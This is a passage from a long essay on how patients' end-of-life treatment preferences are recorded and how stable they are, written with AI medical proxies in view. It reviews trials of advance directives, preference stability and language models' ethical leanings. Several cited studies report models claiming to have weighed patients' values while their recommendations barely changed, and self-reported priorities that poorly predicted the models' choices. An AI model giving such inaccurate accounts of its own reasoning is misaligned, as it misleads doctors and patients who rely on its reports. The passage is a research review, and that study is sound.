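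Philosophers call a preference adaptive if a person has come to want less because less is available. The idea comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster objects to how the preference forms. The fox's desire changes without his choosing or noticing it, because wanting what he can't have is unpleasant. Elster doesn't object to people deliberately training themselves to want what they can get.

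In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader objects to treating people with adaptive preferences as if they lacked autonomy, because many of them know what they are giving up and have made the best of bad options. She considers a preference worrying if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change in better conditions. Khader was writing about women in poverty, and she wanted development agencies to discuss such preferences with the women and improve their options rather than overrule them.

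Unlike the fox, the woman who refuses the operation knows what she is giving up and why. Khader's last condition may still apply to her, and an interviewer can test this by asking whether she would want the operation if a nurse came every day at no cost to her daughter. If she still says no, the lack of a nurse was not the reason. If she says yes, the interviewer should record that her refusal depends on the lack of a nurse, and the hospital should look for one. An adaptive preference is usually a reason to improve someone's options and seldom a reason to disregard their choice, so her refusal should still count if nobody can provide a nurse. Overruling it because she would choose differently with a nurse would impose on her daughter the burden she wanted to prevent.

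The kind of case Elster describes is harder to detect. Someone who has talked herself out of wanting help may also say no when asked to imagine being offered a nurse, although a week with a real nurse might change her mind.

Once a person has lost capacity, nobody can ask her these questions. A clear written refusal should still stand, but a remark about not wanting to be any trouble is much weaker evidence, and it may no longer apply if nursing care has since become available. Constraint can also push people towards more treatment. A patient with the kind of mistrust Ahmad describes might ask for less treatment if she trusted her doctors.

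### What a form leaves out

Forms introduce errors even when the person is well informed and frank. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion* used Portugal's official directive, which has 12 yes-or-no questions. People choose up to three situations in which their answers should apply, such as an incurable terminal disease, so a form can contain 36 answers.

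A yes-or-no answer about a treatment can't include a length of time or a probability. Suppose a man would accept a ventilator for two weeks if he had at least a one-in-ten chance of going home. If he answers yes, he may spend months on the ventilator, and if he answers no, he loses the two-week trial he would have accepted. Either answer misrepresents him, even if he gives the same one every time.

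Halpern ran trials testing how the design of an advance directive affects patients' choices. In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives*, he argues that planning should consider patients' goals and values more broadly. One patient in his 2013 trial rewrote the entire form by hand. The researchers had to exclude him because his choices didn't fit their categories, although he may have expressed his wishes more fully than anyone else in the trial.

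Halpern and colleagues point out that people tend to choose whichever option comes first, and that Five Wishes, a widely used American directive, lists "I want to have life support" first in all three of its clinical scenarios.

### Choices already made on the form

Halpern's trials tested the effect of giving patients a directive with some options already marked. The 2013 trial recruited 132 outpatients aged 50 or over who had incurable lung cancer or another incurable chest disease and no existing directive. The researchers randomly assigned each patient one of three legally valid directives with the same options. One was already marked for comfort-focused care and for refusing five treatments, including CPR and a feeding tube. Another was marked for extending life and accepting those treatments. The third had nothing marked. Patients could reject a marked option by crossing it out and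 initialling a different one.

Halpern repeated the experiment with 515 seriously ill patients at 20 clinics in *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), one of the five large trials of advance care planning described earlier. The table shows how many of the patients who completed a directive chose comfort:

| Option already marked | 2013 trial (94 directives) | 2020 trial (264 directives) |
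|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 77% | 63.5% |
| None | 61% | 49.5% |
| Extending life | 43% | 37.5% |

The 2013 trial found a similar pattern for individual treatments. When the form had refusal already marked, 42% of patients refused CPR, compared with 32% when it was blank and 20% when acceptance was already marked.

Many patients never returned a directive. Counting all of them as not choosing comfort shrinks the gap between the two marked forms from 34 to 19 percentage points in the first trial and from 26 to 12 in the second. This calculation understates the effect on completed directives, which are the ones a proxy would read.

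If the marks only ever pulled patients towards the marked option, about a third of those who completed a directive in the first trial, and a quarter in the second, would have chosen comfort on one form but not on the other. A doctor or an AI proxy who later reads the signed document can't tell these patients from those with firm convictions, and will mistake a population default for the patient's own choice.

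Halpern and colleagues instead infer that many seriously ill people have no deep-seated preferences about care at the end of life and form them when asked. After patients in the 2013 trial returned their directives, an investigator phoned them, explained how the forms differed, read their choices back and offered to change them. Only two of 95 patients made a change, and one of those merely named a different surrogate. Patients were equally satisfied with their planning whichever form they had received. If the inference is right, the directive may not contradict what a patient values, but it makes a mild inclination look like a firm decision. The phone call is weaker evidence than it seems, because people may not like to admit that a printed X swayed them.

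*Structuring healthcare advance directives*, a study of Chinese patients with advanced cancer, also found that defaults affected choices. When the form had life extension already marked, 66% chose it, compared with 37.2% and 58.1% on the two forms with nothing marked. The apparent effect was therefore 29 or eight percentage points, depending on the comparison. When comfort was marked, 32.6% chose it, a smaller share than among Halpern's American patients whose form was marked for extending life. Defaults shift choices a good deal, but they don't erase the differences between groups of patients.

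In the 2020 trial, the forms changed what patients chose but not what happened to them. This is reassuring only while directives have little influence on treatment. A proxy that found and followed every directive would give the X printed on the form much more influence on treatment than it has now.

### Curated lives online

Emails and social media posts avoid the problems of forms, but people choose what to put in them. Several critics of the P4 object that users post the version of their lives they want others to see, and that fear of judgment affects what people say in public.

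Earp and colleagues agree that people's behaviour on social media often doesn't reflect their authentic selves. They would supplement or replace social media data with interviews, questionnaires and health records, and would let people exclude their posts in advance. They also cite research suggesting that some people express themselves more truthfully online, especially if they find it hard to confide in others face to face. People who feel they are more truthful online post more often, and their posts are more personal and emotional, so software might be able to estimate whose posts to trust. They argue that traditional planning has the same weakness as social media, since people also try to impress their doctors and families.

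The last point is correct, but it doesn't make the posts more reliable. If a man presents himself as a devout churchgoer both on Facebook and to his doctor, combining the two sources will raise a system's confidence without improving its accuracy. Frequent, emotional posting is also a weak sign of reliability on this subject, because someone who writes frankly about his divorce may never have mentioned ventilators. Comparing what a person told different audiences, as Marchegiani's retriever would allow, is more promising.

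### How far models move when patients state their values

Even an accurate record of a person's preferences helps little if the model underweights it. Sanjay Basu tested this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, using two cases based on the notes of care workers who serve patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was on chemotherapy and had no primary care. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

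Basu added to each case either one of 12 statements by the patient or a note that the patient had stated no preferences. The statements came in opposite pairs on six subjects: quality versus length of life, risk, cost, autonomy, the burden of treatment, and natural versus conventional treatment. For instance, one patient cared more about quality of life than its length, while another wanted to live as long as possible even with severe side effects. Testing these 13 conditions on two cases with four models gave 104 trials.

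Each model gave a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was, from 1 to 5. The rating when the patient stated no preferences shows the model's built-in leaning. Basu's value sensitivity index measures how far a statement moved the rating, as a share of the largest possible move:

index = |rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4.

Eight of the 12 statements implied either more or less aggressive treatment, and for these Basu also counted how often the rating moved in the direction the statement implied.

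| Model | Rating with no stated preferences | Average index | Moved in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

In every trial with a stated preference and a readable answer, the model's output included a claim to have acknowledged the patient's values, but the ratings moved by an average of only 0.13 to 0.27 of the possible range, or about half a point to 1.1 points. (The paper also describes this as 3% to 7% of the range, which contradicts its own index.) A doctor who reads that the software has considered the patient's values therefore learns almost nothing about whether those values affected the ratings.

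The index somewhat understates how responsive the models were. It averages in the four statements about autonomy and the burden of treatment, which gave the models no reason to recommend more or less aggressive care. Leaving those out raises the averages to between about 0.17 and 0.30. The index also divides every move by four points, even though a model that starts at 2 can move down by only one.

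A model's starting point seems to affect which patients it responds to. Claude and Gemini, which started near the cautious end, moved by an average of two points when the patient wanted to live as long as possible. When she put quality of life first, Claude moved by half a point and Gemini not at all. GPT-5.2, which started higher, moved more for quality of life than for longevity. A small move may be appropriate, because a cautious recommendation may already suit a patient who wants less treatment. The study can't show whether it was, since nobody judged which recommendation was best for each patient.

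The study is also very small. It tested each model once on each version of the two cases, the ratings came from the models themselves, and neither case involved a patient who lacked capacity. Newer models have since replaced these four, so the results are more useful for identifying a kind of error to look for than for estimating its size today.

Basu then tried six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2, using only the heart case. Telling the model to list the patient's values and explain how each affected its decision slightly lowered the index, from 0.167 to 0.146. Telling it either to score each option against several criteria or to state its own default leaning first raised the index to 0.229 and the number of moves in the right direction from four to five out of eight. None of these differences was statistically significant.

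### The model's own priorities

A larger study, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026), gives a better picture of these leanings. It presented 12 models and 25 American physicians with 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, and used their choices to estimate the relative weight each placed on autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Most models' weights fell within the range of the individual physicians' weights. But GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro gave autonomy only 6% to 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

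These percentages depend on judgments about which values each option promotes. When other physicians relabelled the cases, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, but the ranking of models by distance from the physicians stayed largely the same.

The models also answered far more uniformly than the physicians did as a group. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, while in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A doctor with unusual priorities affects her own patients, who can ask for a second opinion. If a hospital uses one model for everybody, the model's priorities become another population default, set without asking patients.

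The leaning can also depend on the kind of case. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 dilemmas about rare diseases and found that all of them favoured justice, mostly in the sense of distributing resources equally. The models favoured it most when a committee was deciding, and gave more weight to autonomy when the decision belonged to an individual. These were different cases, and committees probably appear more often in cases about scarce resources, so the comparison doesn't prove that naming a committee changes a model's answer. But a developer should check whether a proxy gives a patient's wishes less weight when the prompt mentions an ethics committee.

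A patient could tell the model her priorities, but it may not apply them accurately. In the earlier CPR calculation, for example, she could supply her own *k*, the number of times worse it is to withhold CPR wrongly than to give it wrongly. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested a similar instruction in four diagnostic tasks. They told models how bad it would be to miss an illness, to diagnose one wrongly or to defer the decision, then inferred from the models' choices how much weight they had given each outcome. The choices usually moved in the right direction, but often too little or too far. For GPT-5 at its highest reasoning level, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings.

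Asking models to report their priorities worked even less well. The costs they said they would use in a task predicted only 24% to 58% of their decisions, while costs inferred from their behaviour predicted 61% to 82%. A proxy's account of how it weighs a patient's values is therefore poor evidence of how it actually weighs them.

*VISTA* (2026) describes a method that infers a person's values from a few survey answers and adjusts the model's internal processing to reflect them. It improved accuracy overall, but for people who held the majority view, accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 2.1 points on free-text answers. The unadjusted model had already answered some of their questions correctly, and the adjustment made those answers wrong. Personalisation can therefore misrepresent people with majority views too.

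### Checks that catch these errors

An interviewer can best catch errors in what a person says while she still has capacity. The interviewer should speak with her alone for part of the conversation and ask for conditions as well as choices: how long she would accept a ventilator, with what chance of recovery, and what would change her mind. If she refuses a treatment because of money or the burden on her family, the interviewer should ask what she would want without that problem and record both answers. Any form should start blank, and the record should include the exact wording of the questions.

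The interviewer should then explain what doctors would do based on her answers and what would probably happen to her, and ask her to repeat this in her own words. Halpern's phone calls suggest that just reading her choices back may achieve little. If she asked for CPR because she expected to recover fully, her explanation should reveal the mistake.

Checking whether someone else can understand the finished record is also useful. *SpezPat*, a German pilot trial, compared an ordinary directive with one that described the likely complications of lung cancer, to find out which better enabled physicians to make the decisions patients wanted. Patients completed one of the two directives and then said which treatments they would want in nine scenarios. Developers could test an AI proxy in the same way, using scenarios that the patient has not already answered.

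A developer can check the model for errors by rerunning a case with the patient's stated values reversed and the medical facts unchanged. Chandak and colleagues ran a similar test on three models. Reversing the value-laden sentences in a case changed 23% of decisions, while rewording them without changing their meaning changed fewer than 9%, and rerunning the same case changed 3%. Without the rewording comparison, a developer might mistake sensitivity to phrasing for sensitivity to the patient's values.

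The test is most useful when reasonable patients disagree, since some treatments make sense for almost anyone and those recommendations shouldn't change. For the woman with the stroke, a developer could run the case ten times with her statement that she would want CPR and ten times with a statement refusing it. If the proxy gives the same recommendation every time, it is ignoring what she said, even if it describes her wishes respectfully. The developer should repeat the test whenever the model changes, because a new version may have different leanings.

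## How stable stated values are over time

The woman with the stroke said only once, five years ago, that she would want CPR. Even if she understood the odds and spoke freely, she might have answered differently the next morning, and she could have changed her mind since.

### Why answers differ

Suppose a woman tells an interviewer in March that she would accept a ventilator, and in September that she would refuse one. The choice may be so close for her that her answer varies from day to day. Her values may have changed, so that she now cares more about independence than about living longer. Or her values may be the same but her circumstances different, because her husband, who would have looked after her, died in August.

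If her answers are inconsistent, the September answer is no more reliable than the March one, and a proxy needs more answers from her. If her values have changed, the newer answer should replace the older one, at least while she still has capacity. If only her circumstances have changed, both answers are right, and the record should show that she accepts a ventilator if someone can care for her at home and refuses it otherwise.

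Most researchers ask the same question twice and count the people who answer differently, which doesn't distinguish between the possible causes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tried to separate them in a much less serious task, scoring chatbots' replies. It looked at cases where someone had given the same reply different scores. One person gave a neutral reply 87 points one time and 54 another. Another gave 47 points and 1 point to a reply that only repeated the user's words. The study attributed just one case, or 2%, to instability in a genuine preference. People presumably think harder about ventilators than about chatbots, but a different answer is still poor evidence that someone has changed their mind.

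Some changes in stated values are real. *When I do have some time, rather than spend it polishing silver* reports on patients living with an implanted pump that supports a failing heart. Some had rethought their priorities since the operation, while others said their values had not changed.

### The same question ten times in two weeks

Short studies give the best estimate of plain inconsistency, because values and circumstances have little time to change within two weeks. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make repeats harder to recognise.

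A simpler version of the study described each patient by four facts, such as dependent children and past crimes, and a more complicated version used five. The results cover 19 and 52 participants. The table shows how often people departed from their own usual choice on the repeated questions:

| Repeated questions | Four facts per patient | Five facts per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial | 0.5–1.0% | 0.4–1.0% |
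| Meant to be controversial | 4.7–10.3% | 12.1–14.2% |

In the simpler version, only the question with the 10.3% rate really divided people. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18% for controversial questions, which is somewhat higher than its results for individual questions. In the complicated version, only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six questions.

People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the switching. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's other answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact about the patients. People switched most when the two patients were nearly equal by those weights.

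The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions matched about 80% of the time when both sessions were with the same person, compared with 73 to 75% when they were with different people. But this method exaggerates people's inconsistency. When the researchers replaced the participants with a fixed, invented rule, predictions from different sessions still matched only 88% of the time, because 60 choices are too few to determine even a perfectly consistent person's preferences.

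Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the experiment with 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the question involved more trade-offs. Some people's answers just varied, while others came to rely on fewer facts over the sessions, possibly because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were bored. Models trained on people's choices made more errors for participants whose preferences were unstable, and those errors increased over time.

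All these decisions concerned imaginary strangers, and the participants had nothing at stake. People may be more consistent about their own medical treatment, though choices about ventilators can also be closely balanced.

### The limit on accuracy

Inconsistency limits how well any proxy can score. Suppose that a person has a settled preference on a yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer with probability *e*, independently each time. Two of her answers agree if both express the preference or both go against it, so

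*P*(agree) = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

If her answers agree 82% of the time, *e* is 10%, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A proxy that always gave her settled preference would then match her answers only 90% of the time.

Agreement of 82% is realistic. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the dataset of 500 answers per person that several simulation studies use, reports that people reproduced their own earlier answers with 81.7% accuracy. (Some of those answers were numbers that earned partial credit, so the formula fits only roughly.) A proxy's accuracy can exceed 82% because a prediction is compared with only one of the person's answers, so the person has one chance to slip instead of two. The adjusted scores described earlier divide a simulation's accuracy by people's own consistency, so a perfect predictor in this example would score 90 / 82, or 110%, rather than 100%.

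The 90% figure assumes that the person is equally likely to slip on every question. Suppose instead that she has a firm answer to 64% of the questions and answers the other 36% as if by coin toss. Her answers would still agree with each other 82% of the time (64% plus half of 36%), but no proxy could match more than 82% of them. The true limit lies between 82% and 90%. The kidney results suggest a mixture, with almost no slips on easy questions and many on close ones.

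The same reasoning raises estimates of surrogates' accuracy. If patients' answers misstate their settled preferences 10% of the time, independently of their surrogates' mistakes, then surrogates who match 68% of the answers are right about the settled preferences roughly 73% of the time. A system that matches 82% of the answers is right about 90% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the error rate *e* for most of the questions in the surrogate studies, but they show that scoring against a single answer understates a good predictor's accuracy.

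Information about an individual can still make predictions of their answers much more accurate. In Park and Bernstein's revised results, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers to a social survey after two weeks. Always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and simulations based on both interviews and surveys were right 72.8% of the time.

Such figures can be compared directly only if the studies count the same thing. In the complicated kidney study, people made their usual choice about 86% of the time on controversial questions. By the formula, any two of their answers to the same question would agree only about 76% of the time. They were therefore less consistent than the people in the example above, even though 86% is higher than the 82% given there.

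### Months and years

Findings over longer periods seem to contradict each other. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covers 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. But *Stability of end-of-life preferences* (Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) reports that more than 70% of preferences were stable in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures.

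Much of the disagreement comes from how the reviews count. According to Murali and colleagues, the earlier reviews relied on studies that asked twice, a short time apart. Their own review includes studies that asked up to seven times, and it counts a patient as unstable if any answer ever differed. Someone who slips at random has more chances to do so when researchers ask more often. After *n* questions, the probability that her answers are not all the same is

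1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ − *e*ⁿ.

With *e* at 10%, this gives:

| Times asked | People who appear to change |
|---|---|
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 7 | 52% |

Even if nobody in a group ever changed their mind, researchers would therefore classify 82% of the group as stable after asking twice, but most of it as unstable after asking seven times.

The figures in the table rise by about seven percentage points with each extra question. Among the 15 good-quality studies in the 2025 review, the share of patients who changed their answers also rose by about seven points with each extra assessment (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). Neither the length of follow-up nor the gap between assessments made a statistically significant difference, although a gradual change in values should show up more after a longer gap. Fifteen very different studies are too few to settle whether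 time matters, and the estimated effect of the gap, five points per month, would be large if it were real.

In one of the studies in the review, *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues (2019) asked 104 patients whether they would put prolonging life or comfort first, then asked again every month for up to three months. After one month, 19% had changed their answer, which corresponds to an *e* of about 11%. If the changes came only from random errors at that rate, about 30 patients would have changed their answer at least once by the end, allowing for those who left early. The actual number was 33, and the changes went in no consistent direction. Inconsistency would produce this pattern, but changing moods could too.

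Mood probably affects the values people state. Murali and colleagues found studies linking changed preferences to poor health, distress, hopelessness and a mistaken understanding of the prognosis. They also mention an older study that asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotional state. An interviewer who hears a despairing answer on a bad night should ask again on a better day, without treating the first answer as either a random error or a change in values.

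Some changes in stated preferences seem to come from new circumstances rather than new values. *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu, 2021) uses data from the US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans. It covers 5,646 people who reported in two waves whether their living will asked to limit treatment. Of these, 700 (12%) switched. People whose pain had worsened had nearly four times the odds of switching from the default of full treatment to limited treatment, and lower odds of switching the other way. Many of them may always have thought that a longer life was not worth severe pain. If so, a record that included this condition would not have needed correcting when their pain worsened.

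### When the average stays the same

National figures can stay almost the same even when many individuals change their answers. *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time* (Skolarus, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used a survey that asked older Americans in 2012 and 2018 whether they would accept life-prolonging treatment if they were seriously ill, near death and in severe pain. The share who would accept it was 27.4% in 2012 and 27.0% in 2018. Of the 606 people who answered both times, 24% changed their answer, but those who switched towards treatment largely offset those who switched away from it.

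Old answers are safe to use for setting a population default, which depends on how many people want a treatment, not on which people want it. A designer building a proxy for one person can't rely on the national percentages and needs to know how often individuals change their answers.

People who said in 2012 that they would accept life-prolonging treatment in severe pain were also more likely to change their answer six years later than people who had rejected it. Of those who had rejected it, 86% did so again. If the 606 people's 2012 answers matched the national shares, about 440 had rejected treatment and about 166 had accepted it. Roughly 62 of the 440 switched, so about 84 of the 166, or half, must have switched too.

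Auriemma and colleagues also found that refusals were generally steadier than requests. Part of the difference is arithmetic, so it doesn't by itself show that people who refuse treatment have firmer convictions. Suppose that 900 people in 1,000 would refuse a treatment, 100 would want it, and everyone answers wrongly 10% of the time. Then 90 people correctly say they want it, and another 90 say so by mistake. Half of the recorded requests are mistakes, compared with ten of the 820 recorded refusals. This effect should disappear where opinion divides evenly. In the cancer study, 53% of patients initially put prolonging life ahead of comfort, and the patients who never changed their answer were equally divided between the two.

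When a person gives an answer that most people would not give, an AI proxy should ask her a second question while she can still reply. Unusual answers are statistically more likely to be slips, which implies nothing about her judgment. If she gives the same answer again, a slip is much less likely.

Nobody asked the woman with the stroke the second question. Her request for CPR is old, and unusual for someone in her condition. The American figures suggest how well such a request predicts current wishes, although they concern severe pain near death rather than a stroke. People who had accepted treatment six years earlier had about a 50% chance of accepting it again, compared with a 14% chance of acceptance among people who had rejected it. A proxy can't reliably infer from her old request what she would say today, but she is several times more likely to request CPR than if she had earlier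 refused it.

### Illness, health and directives

Auriemma and colleagues found that hospital inpatients and seriously ill outpatients generally had more consistent preferences than older adults without serious illness. This may be because someone who has been on a ventilator knows what she is accepting or refusing, while a healthy person has to imagine it. Murali and colleagues studied only seriously ill patients, so their results don't contradict this finding.

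The comparison is limited because studies of dying patients are often short, and the patients who get worse fastest tend to leave them. Only 44 of the 104 cancer patients were still taking part after three months. The 2014 review also warned that its studies differed too much in their timing and definitions to combine. It found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in preferences, so a developer shouldn't assume that the same illness will shift everyone's preferences in the same direction.

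People who have written an advance directive appear to have very stable end-of-life preferences. Van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues (2018) followed 5,726 Dutch directive holders for six years in *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events*. In each of four questionnaires, about 97 to 98% of those who had recently been through a major event, such as a change in health or a death in the family, said their views were unchanged or stronger.

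This figure is much higher than the others, mainly because the researchers asked people whether their preferences had changed, rather than comparing two answers to the same question about treatment. Someone whose preferences had changed without their noticing would say no. A study of frail patients in London found this mismatch, with some people expecting their preferences to stay the same while their questionnaire answers changed. The Dutch participants were also unusual, because only 7% of the Dutch population had a directive, and the researchers recruited through a right-to-die association and a Christian patients' organisation, whose members probably already had firm views.

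The evidence that advance care planning makes preferences more stable is weak. The 2014 review found more stable preferences among people who had taken part in planning. But among the newer studies, one found that seriously ill patients with an existing plan were more likely to change their preferred place of death, and another found no link. In the trials that tested it, planning between assessments made no significant difference. The simplest explanation is that people with settled views are more likely to write them down. A directive may therefore be good evidence that a preference is stable, even if writing it did not make the preference more stable.

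### Whether values are steadier than treatment choices

If treatment choices change so easily, a proxy might do better to record broad values, such as comfort or independence, and work out the treatments from those. The best-known support for this comes from the London study, *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* (Etkind, Lovell and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 82 frail people, with a median age of 84, to rate six goals from 0 to 4, and repeated the questions after 12 and 24 weeks. The importance of extending life was stable for 61% of participants, while the importance of each of the other five goals, including comfort and independence, was stable for at least 80%.

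But a rating counted as stable if it moved by no more than one point. Most people rated those five goals at 3 or 4, so they could switch between the top two ratings at every interview and still count as stable. Opinions on extending life were more polarised, so those ratings had more room to change.

At the same interviews, participants also named their single most important goal, and 82% of them changed it at least once. Their goals were therefore mostly stable by one measure and mostly unstable by the other. Participants changed their top goal at 66% of opportunities, compared with the 83% expected if they had picked one of the six goals at random each time, so the rankings were not pure noise. But a proxy needs the ranking when two goals conflict, and the ranking was the less stable of the two measures.

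Coarse ratings can also be steady because they reveal little about trade-offs. *Recognizing difficult trade-offs* surveyed about 800 patients in family practices and found a median rating of 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable with as little suffering as possible.

Murali and colleagues found no difference in the rate of change between studies of broad goals and studies of specific preferences, but direct evidence is scarce. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 48 preference measures, of which 26 concerned particular treatments and only four concerned general goals of care.

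A person's reasons may be more stable than their specific choices. Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different?*, had 52 Swedish adults choose and rank their ten most important wishes for the end of life from a deck of 37 cards, with blank cards for anything missing. When participants repeated the exercise 5.5 to 12 months later, they chose a median of 60% of the same cards, compared with about 27% expected by chance. Their explanations seemed steadier than their choices, and some people gave the same reason for choosing a different card. One participant used a blank card to ask to decide when to die, and at the next interview used it to ask for a right to euthanasia.

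That conclusion rests mainly on a close reading of 12 people's interviews, and similar reasons are easier to recognise than identical cards. Reasons also have to connect to a decision. In *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy*, a trial with patients considering a heart pump, the correlation between patients' stated values and their choice about the pump was only 0.17 under usual care, compared with 0.48 among patients who had received help with the decision. Without that help, a proxy could have learned little from patients' stated values about who wanted the pump, even if those values were perfectly stable.

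So the evidence doesn't show that broad values are more stable when the measures are equally demanding. It does strengthen the case for recording people's reasons along with their choices. If someone later answers differently, the recorded reason helps show whether they made a mistake, changed their values, or applied the same value to a new situation.

### How often to ask again

International guidance recommends reviewing advance care plans regularly, but Robinson and colleagues note that the evidence doesn't show how often to do this or which patients to prioritize. The figures above suggest where to focus these reviews.

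Easy questions hardly need repeating, because people in the kidney study changed their answers to them 1% of the time or less. An interviewer should repeat questions that involve a close choice, that drew an unusual answer or that the recommendation depends on. Asking three times over a few weeks and taking the majority answer would cut an error rate of 10% to about 3%. Repetition would not make the answer more accurate for someone who has no preference, but her changing answers would reveal this, and the record could then say that she is undecided.

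After that, a new answer should not automatically overwrite the old one. Suppose that several earlier answers have firmly established what a person preferred, that there is a 5% chance that she has really changed since, and that she slips 10% of the time. If she now gives the opposite answer, the probability that she has changed is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32%.

A slip is still the likelier explanation. If she gives the new answer again a few days later, the probability rises to 81%. The starting assumption matters a great deal:

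| Chance of real change before asking | After one contrary answer | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, such as after an uneventful year | 32% | 81% |
| 20%, such as after a serious illness | 69% | 95% |

These starting chances are only examples. The calculation also assumes that her slips are independent, so the second question should wait until she is rested and in a different mood. An interviewer can often learn more by asking why the answer is different, because a reason such as "My husband has died" is much better evidence than a third yes or no.

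A proxy should therefore ask again mainly in response to events rather than on a fixed schedule. It should arrange a new conversation after a hospital admission, a new prognosis, worsening pain or the loss of a carer, and perhaps once a year otherwise, since people don't always notice that their views have drifted. Weekly questions, though easy for software to ask, would mostly record mistakes and passing moods, and would force ill people to keep thinking about their deaths. Repeated questions may also change the preferences they are meant to measure.

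Like Morrison and his co-authors, Murali and colleagues would rather prepare people for decisions in the moment than rely on wishes recorded in advance. This is good advice for patients who will still be able to speak when the decision comes. But a patient who has lost capacity can't take part, and her family has to guess what she would have said. Her last reliable record is still worth having, as long as the proxy shows when she gave each answer, how many times she confirmed it, and what has happened to her since.

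## How new dilemmas and the AI's own advice change preferences

An interviewer who asks a woman whether she would want a ventilator assumes that she already has a preference. If she has never thought about ventilators, she may have to work out an answer on the spot, and a differently worded question or a suggestion from the AI might have led her to a different one.

### Preferences formed by answering

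Psychologists call this the construction of preference. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed experiments in which two ways of asking for the same preference produced opposite answers. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants chose between two bets, using chips worth 25 cents each:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
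- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

Both bets win nine chips on average, and participants chose them about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the people who had chosen the first bet, 87% put a higher price on the second.

Slovic argues that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds, whereas people who choose focus more on the odds. Neither method obviously reveals the real preference. Several economists tried to make the effect disappear with larger stakes and tighter controls, and mostly failed. It disappeared only in experimental markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent, none of which happens in a questionnaire about ventilators.

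A proxy that collects both ratings and dilemmas could run into the same problem. A woman might rate a long life above independence, then choose independence in every dilemma. Software that compared her ratings with her choices would record a change in her preferences, when only the type of question had changed.

Simon (2008) mentions a comparison from this literature, that preferences are more like the product of architecture than of archaeology, meaning that people build them rather than uncover them. This can't apply to every choice, since people don't build a new preference each time they order coffee. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) argue that people construct preferences when a type of choice is new to them, and that these preferences settle with experience. For example, someone buying a first pushchair doesn't know whether to want a heavy one, which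 may be steadier, or a light one, which may be easier to steer, but a parent who has pushed a heavy one for two years does.

Hoeffler and Ariely tested how preferences become stable by asking 84 students to choose between unpleasant noises, which people don't usually have settled preferences about. The noises differed in loudness, length and pay for listening. Some students only read descriptions at first, and some also heard the noises. Others chose between pairs in which one option was plainly worse, and the rest chose between pairs with real trade-offs. All the students then compared 45 new pairs. Preferences settled fastest among those who had started with real trade-offs. In two further experiments, making a choice and making repeated choices also led to more stable preferences.

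Most people thinking about CPR for the first time are like the first-time parent, so their earliest answers probably deserve the least trust, and practice on hard cases should help. But the students heard the noise they had chosen, whereas people answering a question about three months on a ventilator don't experience it. Practice may therefore make their answers steadier without making them better informed.

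### Fifteen people train a proxy

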